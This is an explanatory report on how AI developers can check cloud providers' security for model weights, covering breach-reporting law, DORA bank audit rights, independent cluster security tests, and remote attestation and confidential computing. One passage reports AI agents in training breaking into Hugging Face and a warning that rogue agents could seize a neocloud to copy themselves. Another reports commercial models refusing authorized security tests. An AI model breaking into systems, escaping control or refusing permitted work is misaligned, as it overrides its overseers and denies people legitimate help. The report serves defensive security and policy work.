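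Customers can read these filings, but a provider has to file only when a breach matters to its own investors. Suppose a thief copied an AI developer's weights from a Microsoft server. The loss might ruin the developer but barely affect Microsoft's profits, so Microsoft might not have to file. The developer would have to file if its own shares were listed, but only if it knew about the theft. Banking groups asked the SEC in 2025 to repeal the rule.

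Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but companies don't have to report incidents under it until CISA's final rule takes effect. According to the Atlantic Council, by March 2026 CISA had postponed that rule to May, and the agency was understaffed and had no confirmed director.

Whatever the rule's final wording, the act exempts companies' reports from public-records requests and lets CISA warn others about a threat without identifying the victim. An AI developer might therefore receive an alert about an attack on an unnamed cloud provider and not know whether it was its own. The secrecy is useful because companies report more frankly when competitors and plaintiffs can't read their reports. The act also covers break-ins that come through a cloud provider, so a developer subject to the rule might have to report its provider's failure,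 if the provider had told the developer about it.

NIS2 is the only one of the three that requires notices to customers. It covers organizations in 18 sectors, including cloud providers and data centers. A provider must warn a national authority within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, then send a fuller notification, and a final report a month after that. EU rules from 2024 treat an incident as significant if a suspected attack has compromised data in a cloud service, so a theft of model weights from a European data center should qualify.

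The provider must also, "where appropriate", tell customers about a significant incident that is likely to harm the service they receive. This wording fits an outage better than the theft of a model, because a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place and the servers running. A provider could therefore argue that its service wasn't harmed. The authority can require the provider to inform the public, but only if it decides that this is in the public interest. NIS2 also depends on national laws, which many EU countries passed late, and a provider may dispute whether NIS2 applies to a break-in at an American site.

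## Audit rights that the law gives to banks

Ordinary cloud customers can inspect very little, but Amazon and Google have both let groups of European banks audit them. European banking regulators had recommended such audits for years. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has barred banks from running their most important work on a cloud unless the contract gives them certain rights, including the right to inspect the provider. A provider that refuses these terms could lose much of its business with European banks, insurers and investment firms.

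### The terms a bank must obtain

DORA contains two lists of required contract terms. The first applies whenever a financial company buys digital services. The contract must state whether the provider may hand important work to subcontractors, and on what conditions. It must also name the countries or regions where the provider will store and process data, and the provider must give notice before changing them. When an incident affects the service, the provider must help the customer, either for free or at a price fixed in advance, so that the customer doesn't have to negotiate during a break-in, when it has little bargaining power.

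The second list applies to "critical or important functions", such as processing payments. The bank, a firm it appoints, and the bank's regulator must have "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", and no other clause may limit those rights in practice. Inspectors can copy documents critical to the provider's operations. The provider must take part in the bank's threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attackers. If the bank leaves, the provider must keep the service running during a transition period.

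DORA protects all data, whether or not it is personal. For example, a bank must be able to end a contract if there is evidence that the provider protects the bank's data badly. An AI developer with the same clause would not need to argue about whether model weights contain personal data.

DORA is weaker on what the provider must report without being asked. The provider has to tell the bank about developments that might affect its ability to deliver the service as agreed. This covers a likely outage, but perhaps not a flaw that let strangers read files for three weeks while the service ran normally. The European Commission's more detailed *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) partly fills this gap by requiring banks to obtain security reports and, "where appropriate", notice of incidents. Neither text requires the provider to list unrepaired machines. A bank can use its audit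 rights to find them, but it has to know what to look for.

The Commission's rules also limit how far a bank can rely on certificates and on audit reports such as SOC 2. The bank must check that these documents are up to date, cover the systems it depends on, and include tests of whether the main controls work. It must also have the right to request a wider scope and to carry out its own audits. Even if it meets these conditions, it may not rely on the documents alone indefinitely. An AI developer, by contrast, may rely on its cloud provider's SOC 2 report alone for as long as it chooses.

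### Financial-services addenda

Cloud providers usually put these rights in a financial-services addendum, which a regulated customer signs alongside the ordinary agreement. The wording varies by provider and negotiation, but DORA sets a minimum. The table compares DORA's minimum for a critical function with the hyperscalers' ordinary terms.

| Subject | Ordinary terms | Minimum for a bank's critical function |
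|---|---|---|
| Who may inspect | At AWS, AWS's usual auditors; at Microsoft and Google, the customer's auditor if data protection or privacy law requires it | The bank, a firm it appoints, and its regulator |
| What they can examine | Mostly finished reports | Premises, data and records, with some copying allowed |
| Incidents | Notice of some breaches | Help for free or at a price fixed in advance |
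| Simulated attacks | At AWS, on the customer's own setup only | Provider takes part in the bank's tests |
| Subcontractors | Provider passes on some data protection duties | Contract states whether they may do critical work, and on what conditions |
| End of the contract | AWS can leave on 30 days' notice | Provider continues the service during a transition period |

Some financial companies have not obtained these terms. Malta's financial regulator reported in October 2026 that some firms' contracts had only part of the required wording and that other firms had no formal contract, according to Legal 500's *MFSA Dear CEO Letter* (2026).

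### Supervision of the providers

DORA also lets regulators examine a provider on behalf of the whole financial sector. Three EU agencies, known together as the European Supervisory Authorities, choose which providers to supervise. They began with financial companies' registers of their technology contracts, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. On November 18, 2025, they designated 19 companies as critical. The list in PwC Legal's *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA* includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. It also includes Equinix and InterXion, which run data center buildings, but none of the neoclouds that host Anthropic or OpenAI.

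One of the three agencies acts as lead overseer for each provider. It can demand audit reports, incident records and information about subcontractors, and it can enter the provider's premises. It assesses the physical security of data centers and can make recommendations on patching and encryption. The providers pay for this oversight through fees.

If a provider withholds information or refuses an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a provider with an annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day, or €500 million over six months.

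The overseer has less power to make a provider fix the problems it finds. The provider has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain why it won't, and the overseer can publicly name a provider whose explanation is inadequate. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to stop using the service. That would also hurt the banks, so regulators would probably hesitate.

The overseer's powers are also limited outside Europe. It can inspect a site in the United States only if the provider consents, the American authorities don't object, and the site relates directly to services for European financial companies. It could not inspect an American data center that only trains Claude, even with Amazon's consent. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators may still have limited control over cloud providers, even though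 some of the designated companies are the providers' EU subsidiaries.

Supervision has been fully operational since January 2026, and a dedicated team from the European Central Bank (ECB) contributes to it, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026). One of the 19 companies, the French telecoms group Orange, described its examination in Alliancy's *Un an après l'application effective de DORA*. The examiners looked at how Orange tracks flaws, raises alerts and writes contracts with financial customers. The examination has lasted a year, and the company does not expect the result before February 2027. Orange has already reduced about 30 points of concern to nine by improving its governance, record-keeping and procedures. This suggests that examiners can get a provider to change its practices before they issue a formal recommendation.

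The supervisors have also started to look at threats from AI. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks from frontier AI* (July 2026) says that the supervisors had asked relevant providers how they were managing these threats and expected to include the subject in their 2027 examinations. At a conference in Paris on December 2, Denis Beau of the Bank of France suggested that regulators could eventually set deadlines for installing security patches, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. If the deadlines covered cloud providers' shared systems, AI developers would benefit too.

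AI developers have no right to see what the supervisors find. The overseer sends its recommendations to the provider and to financial regulators, who tell banks about the risks. It names a provider publicly only for certain failures, such as ignoring a recommendation or a demand for information. Developers matter in this process mainly as customers outside finance whom a recommendation could affect. Before making a recommendation, the overseer gives the provider 30 days to show what those effects would be.

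### One audit for many banks

Banks can use their inspection rights together in a pooled audit, in which several customers of the same provider agree on what to examine, send one team and share the results. Europe's Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, founded in 2017, represents more than 50 financial institutions. BrightTALK's *Pooled audits* reports that Commerzbank takes part and that participants also agree on how to compensate one another for the work.

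According to AWS, the group's 2024 audit ran from February to December. Auditors from member institutions did all their fieldwork on site, at one AWS location in Europe and one in North America. They examined selected services and company-wide controls, using a catalogue from the Cloud Security Alliance. They asked how AWS controls privileged staff accounts, approves changes to its systems, detects incidents, preserves evidence and manages its suppliers. These topics overlap with much of what an AI developer would want to know about configuration, access and incidents.

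AWS did not name the two locations or say whether either was a data center. AWS says the auditors did the previous year's fieldwork partly by video and through an online evidence portal, and partly at Amazon's second headquarters in Arlington, Virginia. That audit covered Amazon's service for renting virtual machines and its Frankfurt region, among other things, but the auditors worked from samples, as SOC 2 auditors do. *Earning customer trust through a pandemic* (Urbas, 2021) reports that the same group's 2020 audit of Google was entirely remote. A pooled audit can therefore be thorough without anyone opening a server or watching a technician work.

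The results of the 2023 audit went only to the participating institutions and their regulators. AWS published praise from the auditors, but not how many problems they found or how serious those were. An outsider can tell that AWS accepts this kind of inspection, but not how well AWS did.

Starting a new audit group can be slow. In January 2025, WCIT, a professional body for technologists in the City of London, announced the first pooled cloud audit for a group of British and global banks, carried out with the accounting firm Grant Thornton (WCIT, 2025). WCIT had started looking into the idea five years earlier.

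### Britain and the United States

Britain has its own regime for critical third parties under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and the Bank of England and the two main financial regulators can then set rules for them, demand information and investigate. A designated supplier must report serious incidents to the regulators and to the affected financial companies. In January 2026, the British and EU authorities agreed to cooperate on supervising critical suppliers, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

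A regulator can also strengthen a bank's request for information without using these powers. CNA reports that Britain's banking regulator has just urged lenders to plan for AI advances that threaten their encryption. A bank can now cite the regulator's request when it asks its cloud provider which algorithms protect its data. Anthropic also needs to know which algorithms protect its data, but no regulator is asking it for a plan.

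In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act lets federal regulators examine work that an outside company does for a bank as if the bank did it on its own premises. They don't need to designate the company first. A separate rule requires service providers to notify banks of computer incidents that disrupt their services for four hours or more. Like DORA's reporting clause, this rule mainly covers outages.

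American banks have also bargained collectively for better information without a law that sets the terms. In May 2023, after a US Treasury report on cloud computing, a steering group of officials and companies began work on transparency and other topics, according to ABA Banking Journal (2023). The financial industry's coordinating council (FSSCC) shared a draft of its *Cloud Outsourcing Issues and Considerations* (2024) with Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft in March 2024 and met with them twice in April.

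The banks wanted detailed descriptions of each cloud service, including the other services it depends on, and evidence that providers test their systems. Some providers publicly accepted the recommendations, and others quietly built them into their products, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). This is encouraging for AI developers, but the banks had the Treasury's support, and their regulators could examine the same providers.

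### Complaints from banks and providers

French banks told Alliancy that they have to renegotiate every technology contract to include about 20 required clauses, and that the largest American suppliers have more bargaining power than they do. The banks want the European Commission to write standard clauses. Under DORA, a provider that wants a bank's critical work can't refuse an audit clause outright, but it can still use its bargaining power to argue about notice periods, fees and how many auditors may come.

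DORA allows the very smallest financial companies to agree that an independent firm will use their inspection rights for them. This saves both sides money, but the provider appoints the firm, so the customer again relies on an auditor it didn't choose.

Providers complain mainly about the work involved. Orange assembled a team of security, technical and legal experts, hired outside lawyers, and had to show that the entire company complied, not just the division that serves banks. The examination took a year, which is also a long time for a customer to wait for answers. Orange would like future examinations to take three to five months.

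DORA also requires banks to report their own major incidents to regulators, and France's banking federation estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the reports were unnecessary. The federation has an interest in lighter rules, but its estimate suggests a developer that wants to hear about every sign of a break-in within 24 hours would need staff to sort through false alarms.

A more basic limitation is that financial supervisors worry mostly about services that stop working. Financial companies in the EU reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. About 29 percent began with failures at outside suppliers, and only about 10 percent were cybersecurity incidents. The ECB's planned review of cloud use focuses on whether banks can keep operating if a supplier fails, according to Libnanews' *Banks*.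 DORA covers confidentiality too, but a regime for AI developers would have to give it much more weight.

### What AI developers could copy

A bank can truthfully tell Amazon that the law forbids it to sign a contract without audit rights, but Anthropic can't, because no law stops it from renting servers it has no right to inspect. Anthropic could create a weaker constraint by promising, in the safety framework that SB 53 obliges it to follow, to keep its most capable models only with hosts that accept inspections. That would give it a legal reason to insist on inspections. But it could rewrite the framework, and a competitor that had made no such promise could rent the chips while Anthropic was still negotiating.

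Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that when a European bank uses an AI model for a critical function, it must obtain audit rights and subcontracting terms from the developer. If Anthropic runs that model on rented servers, it needs its cloud provider's cooperation to keep its promises to the bank. This gives Anthropic a good argument for better terms on the machines that serve the bank, but not for training clusters or unreleased models. The argument also helps little when the bank buys Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, because the bank's contract is then with Amazon.

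Regulators may eventually supervise AI developers directly. Marc Andries, who helps direct the EU's oversight of critical providers, told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining the regime and would probably meet the criteria in future. DORA lets a company apply to be designated a critical provider and requires an answer within six months. An overseer could then demand information from Anthropic about the companies it rents from, but Anthropic would be the one under examination and would gain no new right to question those companies.

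Developers could write most of DORA's terms into their contracts without legislation, including inspections, help during incidents, simulated attacks and conditions for subcontractors. They could also copy the pooled audit. At a host that Anthropic and OpenAI share, one independent firm could examine what both rely on, such as the identity service, the management network and staff vetting, and report separately to each developer on that developer's machines. Separate reports would matter a lot with only two customers in the group, because Anthropic would know that any finding about someone else's cluster concerned OpenAI.

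Joining the banks' audits might be quicker for an AI developer than starting a new group. The Commission's rules allow banks to pool audits with other "firms" that use the same provider, which seems to include AI developers. But the banks and the provider would have to agree, and the audit would probably cover the services that banks use, not the newest AI clusters.

Some parts of the banking model need legislation. A private contract can't authorize a public supervisor to demand records or fine a provider that refuses. It also can't bind a subcontractor that hasn't signed it. DORA, by contrast, lets the overseer request information about subcontractors even when the bank has no contract with them. Small developers need legislation most, since a provider can easily turn down their business. If the law required every developer to obtain the same rights, none would lose its place in the queue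 for chips by insisting on them.

Any joint effort also has to comply with competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed not to rent from any host that refused an audit, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal boycott, even if its purpose was security. DORA lets financial companies share information about cyber threats but requires them to respect competition policy when they do. If Congress has extended it again, the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act exempts some exchanges of threat information from antitrust law, but it does not cover joint bargaining.

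American banks' approach is probably safer. Developers could publish a common list of questions and hire the same auditor, while each decides alone where to rent and what to pay. They would need to choose carefully where to organize this, because Google and Microsoft, which would be among the companies inspected, helped found the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's main safety body. The auditor would also have to keep prices, chip counts and training dates out of the shared report, since rivals could use them to coordinate what they buy or charge.

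## Testing and attestation by the customer

An AI developer without a bank's audit rights can still check part of its cloud provider's security itself. It can test the machines it rents, and it can require proof of which firmware and software a machine started with before sending it weights. The results don't depend on the provider's own description of its security. But both methods reveal much more about the server than about the staff, storage services and management network around it.

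### Tests from inside a rented cluster

From April to July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers, mostly neoclouds, for SemiAnalysis. Their free program takes a few minutes to compare a machine's software and firmware versions with a list of minimum versions, which SemiAnalysis updates daily from manufacturers' security bulletins. The researchers also looked for signs of other customers on the same equipment and asked providers and customers how the systems worked.

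They searched only for weaknesses that were already public, some for more than three years, so an attacker could have started from the same information.

At one provider, all the software on a shared cluster was more than two years out of date, and customers shared machines against the advice of the software's maker. Researchers showed that one tenant could run commands inside another's environment. They built the demonstration in an afternoon and ran it against a second account that the provider had set up for them, so they did not touch anyone else's data. Another tenant on the same equipment sold access to AI models, so the weakness also exposed its customers' prompts.

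At another provider, the researchers could see 532 machine names and endpoints on the network that connects the servers, including the names of other customers. They stopped the test there. This case probably dates from November 2025, before the main round. Seeing a name is much less serious than reading a file, but it can help a thief find a target. It also showed that the barrier between customers was not working properly. On a third network, the researchers had rented four machines but could find 80 machines. That provider also held a single key that would have given anyone who stole it full control of every server in the cluster.

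The monitoring key described earlier, which gave read access to every tenant's data, exposed how busy each customer's chips were and the names of some projects. The customers included banks, telephone companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency.

Some providers had not installed Nvidia's fix for the container escape flaw that Wiz reported in July 2025. At several of them, the researchers got out of a container but did not try to get past the virtual machine around it. They concluded that putting every container inside a virtual machine is much safer than relying on containers alone, because one late patch is then less likely to expose another customer.

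Providers responded at very different speeds. The one that had exposed the intelligence agency's data fixed the problem within a week. The one with the two-year-old software took a few months and needed several reminders, although the fix was mainly to update a program and follow its maker's advice. The provider whose network revealed 80 machines said it had rushed to hand over the cluster, which was not yet ready for production.

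### Mixed results at Azure, and the limits of the study

A single verdict on a provider can mislead, as Microsoft's Azure shows. In one comparison, Azure met all of the researchers' four minimum versions, while an unnamed low-rated provider met none. Azure's container service also passed checks on two programs that help keep containers apart. But the researchers also found an Nvidia driver on Azure that was older than the minimum. A developer that rents from Microsoft therefore needs results for the type of machine it uses, and preferably for its own machines.

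In September, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) rated 77 providers. Azure fell from Gold to Silver, Google Cloud rose to Gold, and Crusoe, Oracle's subcontractor, dropped to Bronze. Each rating combines ten categories, including support and performance, so a lower grade does not necessarily mean worse security. The ratings are for clusters that the provider manages for the customer, whereas frontier developers usually manage their own.

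The security study has several other limits. Providers supplied the clusters and knew who would test them, so they had a reason to offer machines in good condition, though the unfinished cluster shows they didn't always do so. Each check covers one moment, and a provider could fall behind again the following month. The researchers mostly report individual cases rather than failure rates, and they leave most of the providers unnamed. A test from a customer's machine also reaches very little of a hyperscaler's storage, identity or management systems. SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the industry, also used the article to advertise its coming ratings. These limits make it harder to assess the claim in the article's title that most neoclouds are bad at security. They cast little doubt on the individual flaws, since providers confirmed the repairs or the researchers verified them.

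At least one large customer has reached a similar view. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, said that only one of the neoclouds he had looked at isolated customers' work well enough for him to consider using it for Databricks' own customers, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds*. He also said that some leading neoclouds did not understand the basics of tenant isolation or physical security. Nebius had separately disclosed that Databricks chose it for AI research after a "rigorous evaluation". So a customer can sometimes learn enough to reject one neocloud and choose another.

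Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned in September that AI agents acting without permission might take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?*. Two months earlier, agents that OpenAI was training had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. If agents did something similar on a rented cluster, they would already be inside one tenant's environment, and the barriers between tenants would have to keep them out of the others.

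### What a developer can test for itself

A frontier developer could check versions on every machine every day, instead of on a sample once a year. On bare-metal servers, it can read the firmware versions of some components, such as network cards, and compare them with the manufacturers' bulletins. It could then compile part of the daily list of unrepaired servers without the provider's help.

The developer can also rent a second account and check whether it can see either account's machines, storage or measurements from the other. Contracts usually confine testing to the customer's own account, so the developer should get written permission before it tests anything shared. It may also need suitable AI tools. Nanos and colleagues found that commercial models often refused to help with authorized tests, which pushed the researchers toward weaker open models. Anthropic and OpenAI can use their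 own models without those restrictions.

A test that finds a weakness is strong evidence, but one that finds nothing is harder to interpret. If a server can't reach the management network, the provider has probably isolated that network well, but the test doesn't show whether the controllers on it run firmware that is three years old. To check components it can't reach, the developer needs either the provider's records or proof from the hardware.

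### How a machine proves what it started

Remote attestation gives a distant customer evidence about a machine's firmware and software. It relies on a key inside the hardware, and it usually begins with measured boot.

When the machine starts, protected code calculates a hash of the first piece of firmware before running it. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and changing the file even slightly produces a different hash. The first piece of firmware then hashes the next piece, and so on. A security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), or a protected part of the processor, combines the results in a register:

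new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

Software can add to this register but cannot set it to an arbitrary value. A malicious replacement for an early component therefore cannot erase its own hash later in the start-up.

The hardware then signs a report with its private key. *SoK*, a review of confidential computing in public clouds by Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), explains that AMD's report contains the firmware version, measurements of the virtual machine's initial state, and 64 bytes that the customer supplies. The customer fills those bytes with a fresh random number so that nobody can answer its request with a report from before a problem arose. AMD's signing key also depends on the firmware version, and a chain of certificates links the key to AMD. Intel's report works in a similar way.

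Next, a program called the verifier checks the signature and compares the report with reference values, which are the hashes and versions that the developer accepts. If everything matches, the developer's key server releases the key that decrypts the weights.

The developer could use this to enforce patching directly. Suppose AMD releases a firmware fix on March 1, and the developer raises its minimum version on March 8. From then on, a server that starts with the old firmware does not get the key, whatever the provider has said about patching. The developer would lose the use of that server until the provider installed the fix.

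A server that received the key on February 20 is harder to deal with, because it has already decrypted the weights. The developer would have to request a new report regularly, perhaps every day, and clear the weights from any machine that failed the check. If the key server checks machines only at start-up, the old firmware could stay in use for months.

### What a valid report proves

The table assumes that the hardware works as designed and that the developer runs its own verifier.

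| Subject | What a valid report can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Versions of the processor's firmware and of other measured software | Unknown flaws; firmware on drives, switches and management controllers that produce no reports |
| Configuration | Whether memory protection is on and debugging is off | Separation of networks; handling of backups and old disks |
| Staff access | That a mode designed to block the provider's software is on | Who entered the building, opened the server or logged in to the management network |
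| Incident history | That the machine started with approved software this time | Earlier break-ins, stolen passwords and missing logs |
| Physical tampering | Changes to measured firmware | Equipment that someone has attached to the server |

Even the first row is less complete than it looks. Eisoldt and colleagues write that the initial measurement of an AMD virtual machine typically covers only its virtual firmware, unless the operator adds a procedure that also measures the operating system's core. And the start-up measurements don't change if an attacker takes over an approved program while it is running.

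A hash is also useful only if someone knows what is in the file. If a provider writes its own firmware and keeps the code secret, a matching hash proves that the provider has not changed the firmware since the developer last approved it, but the firmware could have had a serious flaw all along.

### When the provider takes part in the check

Confidential computing is supposed to protect customers even from their cloud provider. Eisoldt and colleagues examined the major clouds' confidential virtual machines and found that every provider kept control of critical parts of the trusted software. Some also intervened in the attestation process. The researchers argue that this contradicts the providers' claims, because customers still have to trust the provider. Their review dates from March 2025, and individual services may have improved since.

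*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) similarly notes that providers do not always supply evidence for the whole software stack. Customers often learn about the platform and how the virtual machine started, but little about the code running inside it. An AI developer writes most of that code itself, so its more serious problem is firmware that the provider supplies and won't let the developer inspect.

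Some clouds replace the physical TPM with a virtual one, software that imitates the chip. A virtual TPM typically keeps its permanent storage in a file on the host. Eisoldt and colleagues explain that encrypting this file hides its contents but does not necessarily stop someone from altering it or restoring an older copy.

The protection also depends on who vouches for the signature. AMD and Intel vouch for reports from their processors, but Amazon vouches for reports from Nitro Enclaves, its own protected environments. A developer can use such a report to detect that an intruder has replaced its program. The report gives less protection against Amazon itself, because Amazon controls both the hardware and the signing system. Amazon backs the Nitro design with a contractual promise and a review by NCC Group, but then the developer is again relying on a promise and an audit.

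### Confidential computing on AI chips

The AI chips need protection as well as the processor's memory, because they hold the decrypted weights while the model runs. Nvidia first offered confidential computing on a large scale with its H100 chip. The H100 encrypts the data it exchanges with the processor, but according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), it does not encrypt its own memory or protect the fast links between H100s. When the paper appeared in September 2025, only Microsoft and Google offered H100s with confidential computing for production use.

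Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, closes the second gap. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the chips encrypt both their connection to the processor and the links between them. The customer verifies an Intel report on the virtual machine and an Nvidia report on the chip. The chip releases its session keys only after this check succeeds.

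Researchers disagree about whether Blackwell also encrypts its own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* describes memory encryption as a new feature, but no cloud offered Blackwell chips in confidential mode when the paper was written. Yin and Wang (2026) tested the chips and wrote in *The Serialized Bridge* that an access barrier protects the memory instead. Calculations on the chip ran at almost exactly the normal speed, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since fast encryption hardware might have the same result. The answer matters mainly for physical attacks, because a working access barrier would stop the host's software from reading the weights even if the memory weren't encrypted.

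Outsiders have had trouble settling such questions. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2025 study, was an attempt to reconstruct how Nvidia's system works so that other researchers would have a basis for testing its security. Until more of them test it, a developer relies heavily on Nvidia's own account.

Yin and Wang also found a gap in what customers can verify. In a server with eight Blackwell chips, the provider's software controls the switches that connect the chips and assigns the chips to customers. A customer can check its processor and its chips, but the attestation report does not cover the switch software or its routing settings, so the provider could make a mistake in dividing the chips that no report would show. A developer can reduce this risk by renting all eight chips. It would still need to protect the connections to other servers, which any large training run depends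 on and which the researchers did not test.

Confidential computing also takes up scarce capacity. Yin and Wang found that it made a Blackwell server produce text 13 to 27 percent more slowly, mostly because of slow transfers between the processor and the chips. A developer that serves its users with 100,000 chips and loses 20 percent of their output would need 125,000 chips to do the same work. But software changes can recover much of the loss. One setting recovered 57 percent of it in one of the tests, which in this example would reduce the extra chips from 25,000 to about 9,400. A more complicated change recovered up to 92 percent in some runs. Many of these results come from single runs, and Yin and Wang work for Phala, a company that promotes confidential computing, so a developer should repeat the measurements with its own models.

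A developer may also run the same model on chips that lack these features. Google's TPU chips did not yet support confidential computing, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the blogger elsiejang1. Anthropic runs its models on TPUs as well as Nvidia's chips, so a thief could find an easier copy to steal even if protection on the Nvidia chips were perfect.

### Anthropic's design for protected inference

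The white paper that Habryka cited in his dispute with Anthropic shows how a developer might combine these tools. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the two companies set out a design for running a model without letting the host read its weights. (Pattern Labs, an AI security company, now calls itself Irregular.)

The developer encrypts the weights before storing them in the cloud. On the cloud server, a small program starts inside a protected environment and sends the key server an attestation report containing a newly created public key. The key server checks the report and uses the public key to encrypt the decryption key for the weights, so that only this program can read it. The program then decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips.

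In this design, a thief who exploited a flaw in the provider's storage service would get only encrypted files. The developer would still want to hear about the flaw, but would have time to respond.

Choosing where to run the key server is difficult. Using the host's own key service is convenient, but the host could then bypass the access rules and decrypt the weights, and an intruder who took over the developer's cloud account could change those rules. If the developer runs the key server on its own machine, it has to secure both that machine and the connection to the cloud. The third option is to run the key server inside the protected environment, which RAND's two highest security levels effectively require. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is hard to build because some protected environments have no permanent storage.

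The developer must also keep the list of approved programs current. When it replaces a flawed version of a program, it has to stop the key server from accepting the old one. Otherwise an attacker could run the flawed version and still receive the key.

To check that a hash corresponds to readable source code, the developer and the host can each compile the program from the same source and compare the results. If the two files match exactly, neither party has secretly added anything to the version that runs. This works only if the build process gives identical results every time, and many ordinary build processes don't.

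Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes the version the company was exploring for Claude. A small loader runs on its own virtual machine and accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed. Most of the other serving software stays outside that machine, where Anthropic can change it often without putting the weights at risk.

But Anthropic also wrote in the post that some AI chips could not yet share encrypted memory with the processor, so it would rely on its computing providers to secure the physical data center and the virtualization software. These are two of the areas it can see least. A provider that was late to patch the virtualization software could still expose the weights, even if the loader's attestation report were valid. Anthropic called the work early research and did not say where it had used the design.

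### Physical attacks and the manufacturers' replies

In 2025, several academic teams showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of widely used Intel and AMD processors and, in some cases, fake an attestation report. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to prevent such attacks. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which calls for AI chips with tamper protection, also notes that commercial products exclude physical attacks from the threats they cover.

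The manufacturers' position is reasonable for most customers, who worry about hackers far more than about the staff in a guarded building. It helps less in the dispute between Habryka and Karnofsky, which concerned people who could already reach the machines. Attestation cannot replace visit records and staff vetting against such people, because it relies on the provider to keep attackers away from the hardware.

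A thief who obtained one machine's signing key might also use a faked report to make a computer outside the data center look like an approved server and ask for the weights. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes tying a virtual machine's report to a physical machine in a known data center. With AMD processors, a developer could take a simpler step. Their reports can include a number unique to each chip, so the developer could ask the host for a list of its chips and reject all others. Either measure would make a stolen key less useful to an outsider, but wouldn't stop a dishonest host.

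Attestation also depends on its signature algorithm. Pattern Labs and Anthropic listed a mathematical breakthrough among the risks in 2025, when it seemed fairly remote. After the December 2026 announcement, a developer's list of algorithms to replace should include those used to sign attestation reports.

### Public logs and independent firmware reviews

Apple has gone further than the cloud providers in letting outsiders inspect the software behind an attestation report. Its Private Cloud Compute service, announced in 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple records the hash of each version of the server software in a public log that it can add to but cannot alter without being detected. It also publishes the software for researchers to examine. A customer's device sends a request only to a server whose attestation report matches an entry in the log.

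A cloud provider could do the same for the firmware and virtualization software on its AI servers. The log would make it much harder for the provider to run a special version on one customer's machines without leaving evidence, although it would not prove that the software was safe. It would not have to list which servers run each version, so it would give attackers little help. Apple had an easier task because it designs the processors, the servers and the devices that check them. A neocloud would need cooperation from Nvidia, the server maker and several firmware suppliers.

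Such systems may become more common among AI developers. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates about a 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch one by mid-2027. The essay also points out that the same barriers can protect both users' questions and the model's weights, so a developer could justify the cost partly on privacy grounds.

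Someone still has to look for flaws in the firmware. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data center equipment, runs a program for this called SAFE. A device maker pays an approved security firm to review its firmware, and the firm publishes a short report that includes the hash of the version it examined. A developer could compare that hash with the one in an attestation report to check whether its server runs the reviewed version. Device makers can keep their source code private, and one review can serve every customer.

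A firmware review applies to only one version. If the manufacturer later fixes a flaw, the new firmware has a new hash and needs at least a partial review. A developer that insisted on reviewed firmware might have to choose between an old, reviewed version and a new, unreviewed one with an urgent fix. It would usually be safer to install the fix and have the reviewer examine the changes afterward.

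### Why developers take bare metal

Most of these methods are meant to show whether the provider's software is safe. A developer that rents bare-metal servers avoids much of that software and doesn't share the machines with other customers.

Some providers extend this separation to the whole cluster. Lambda's *Superclusters Security Overview* (2025) describes clusters in which one customer has sole use of the outer firewall and everything behind it, so no other tenants share the storage or internal network. The weaknesses that SemiAnalysis's tests found in shared networks and monitoring systems would be much less of a concern in such a cluster.

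Developers also restrict the operator's access so that a lost key or stolen login does less harm. The provider with one key to every server could have caused enormous damage by losing it. An operator usually needs to read temperatures, error counts and signs of failing parts, which doesn't require changing the developer's files. If the operator's access is read-only, someone who steals a staff member's login can learn about the cluster but can't easily install a program on it. Lambda also lets customers revoke its access at any time.

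The developer can check part of this promise itself. It controls the operating system on a bare-metal server, so it can list every account and key that allows a login and remove the provider's. It can't inspect the management controller in the same way, and Lambda's diagram of its clusters includes a management network, so the developer should ask whether revoking access covers that network too. Either way, a technician with a key to the rack could still reach the hardware.

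Bare metal also gives the developer more work. The developer has to patch the drivers, container software and operating system, which make up much of SemiAnalysis's list of minimum versions. A developer that fell two years behind on these patches would have the same weaknesses as a careless neocloud, although it would know about them.

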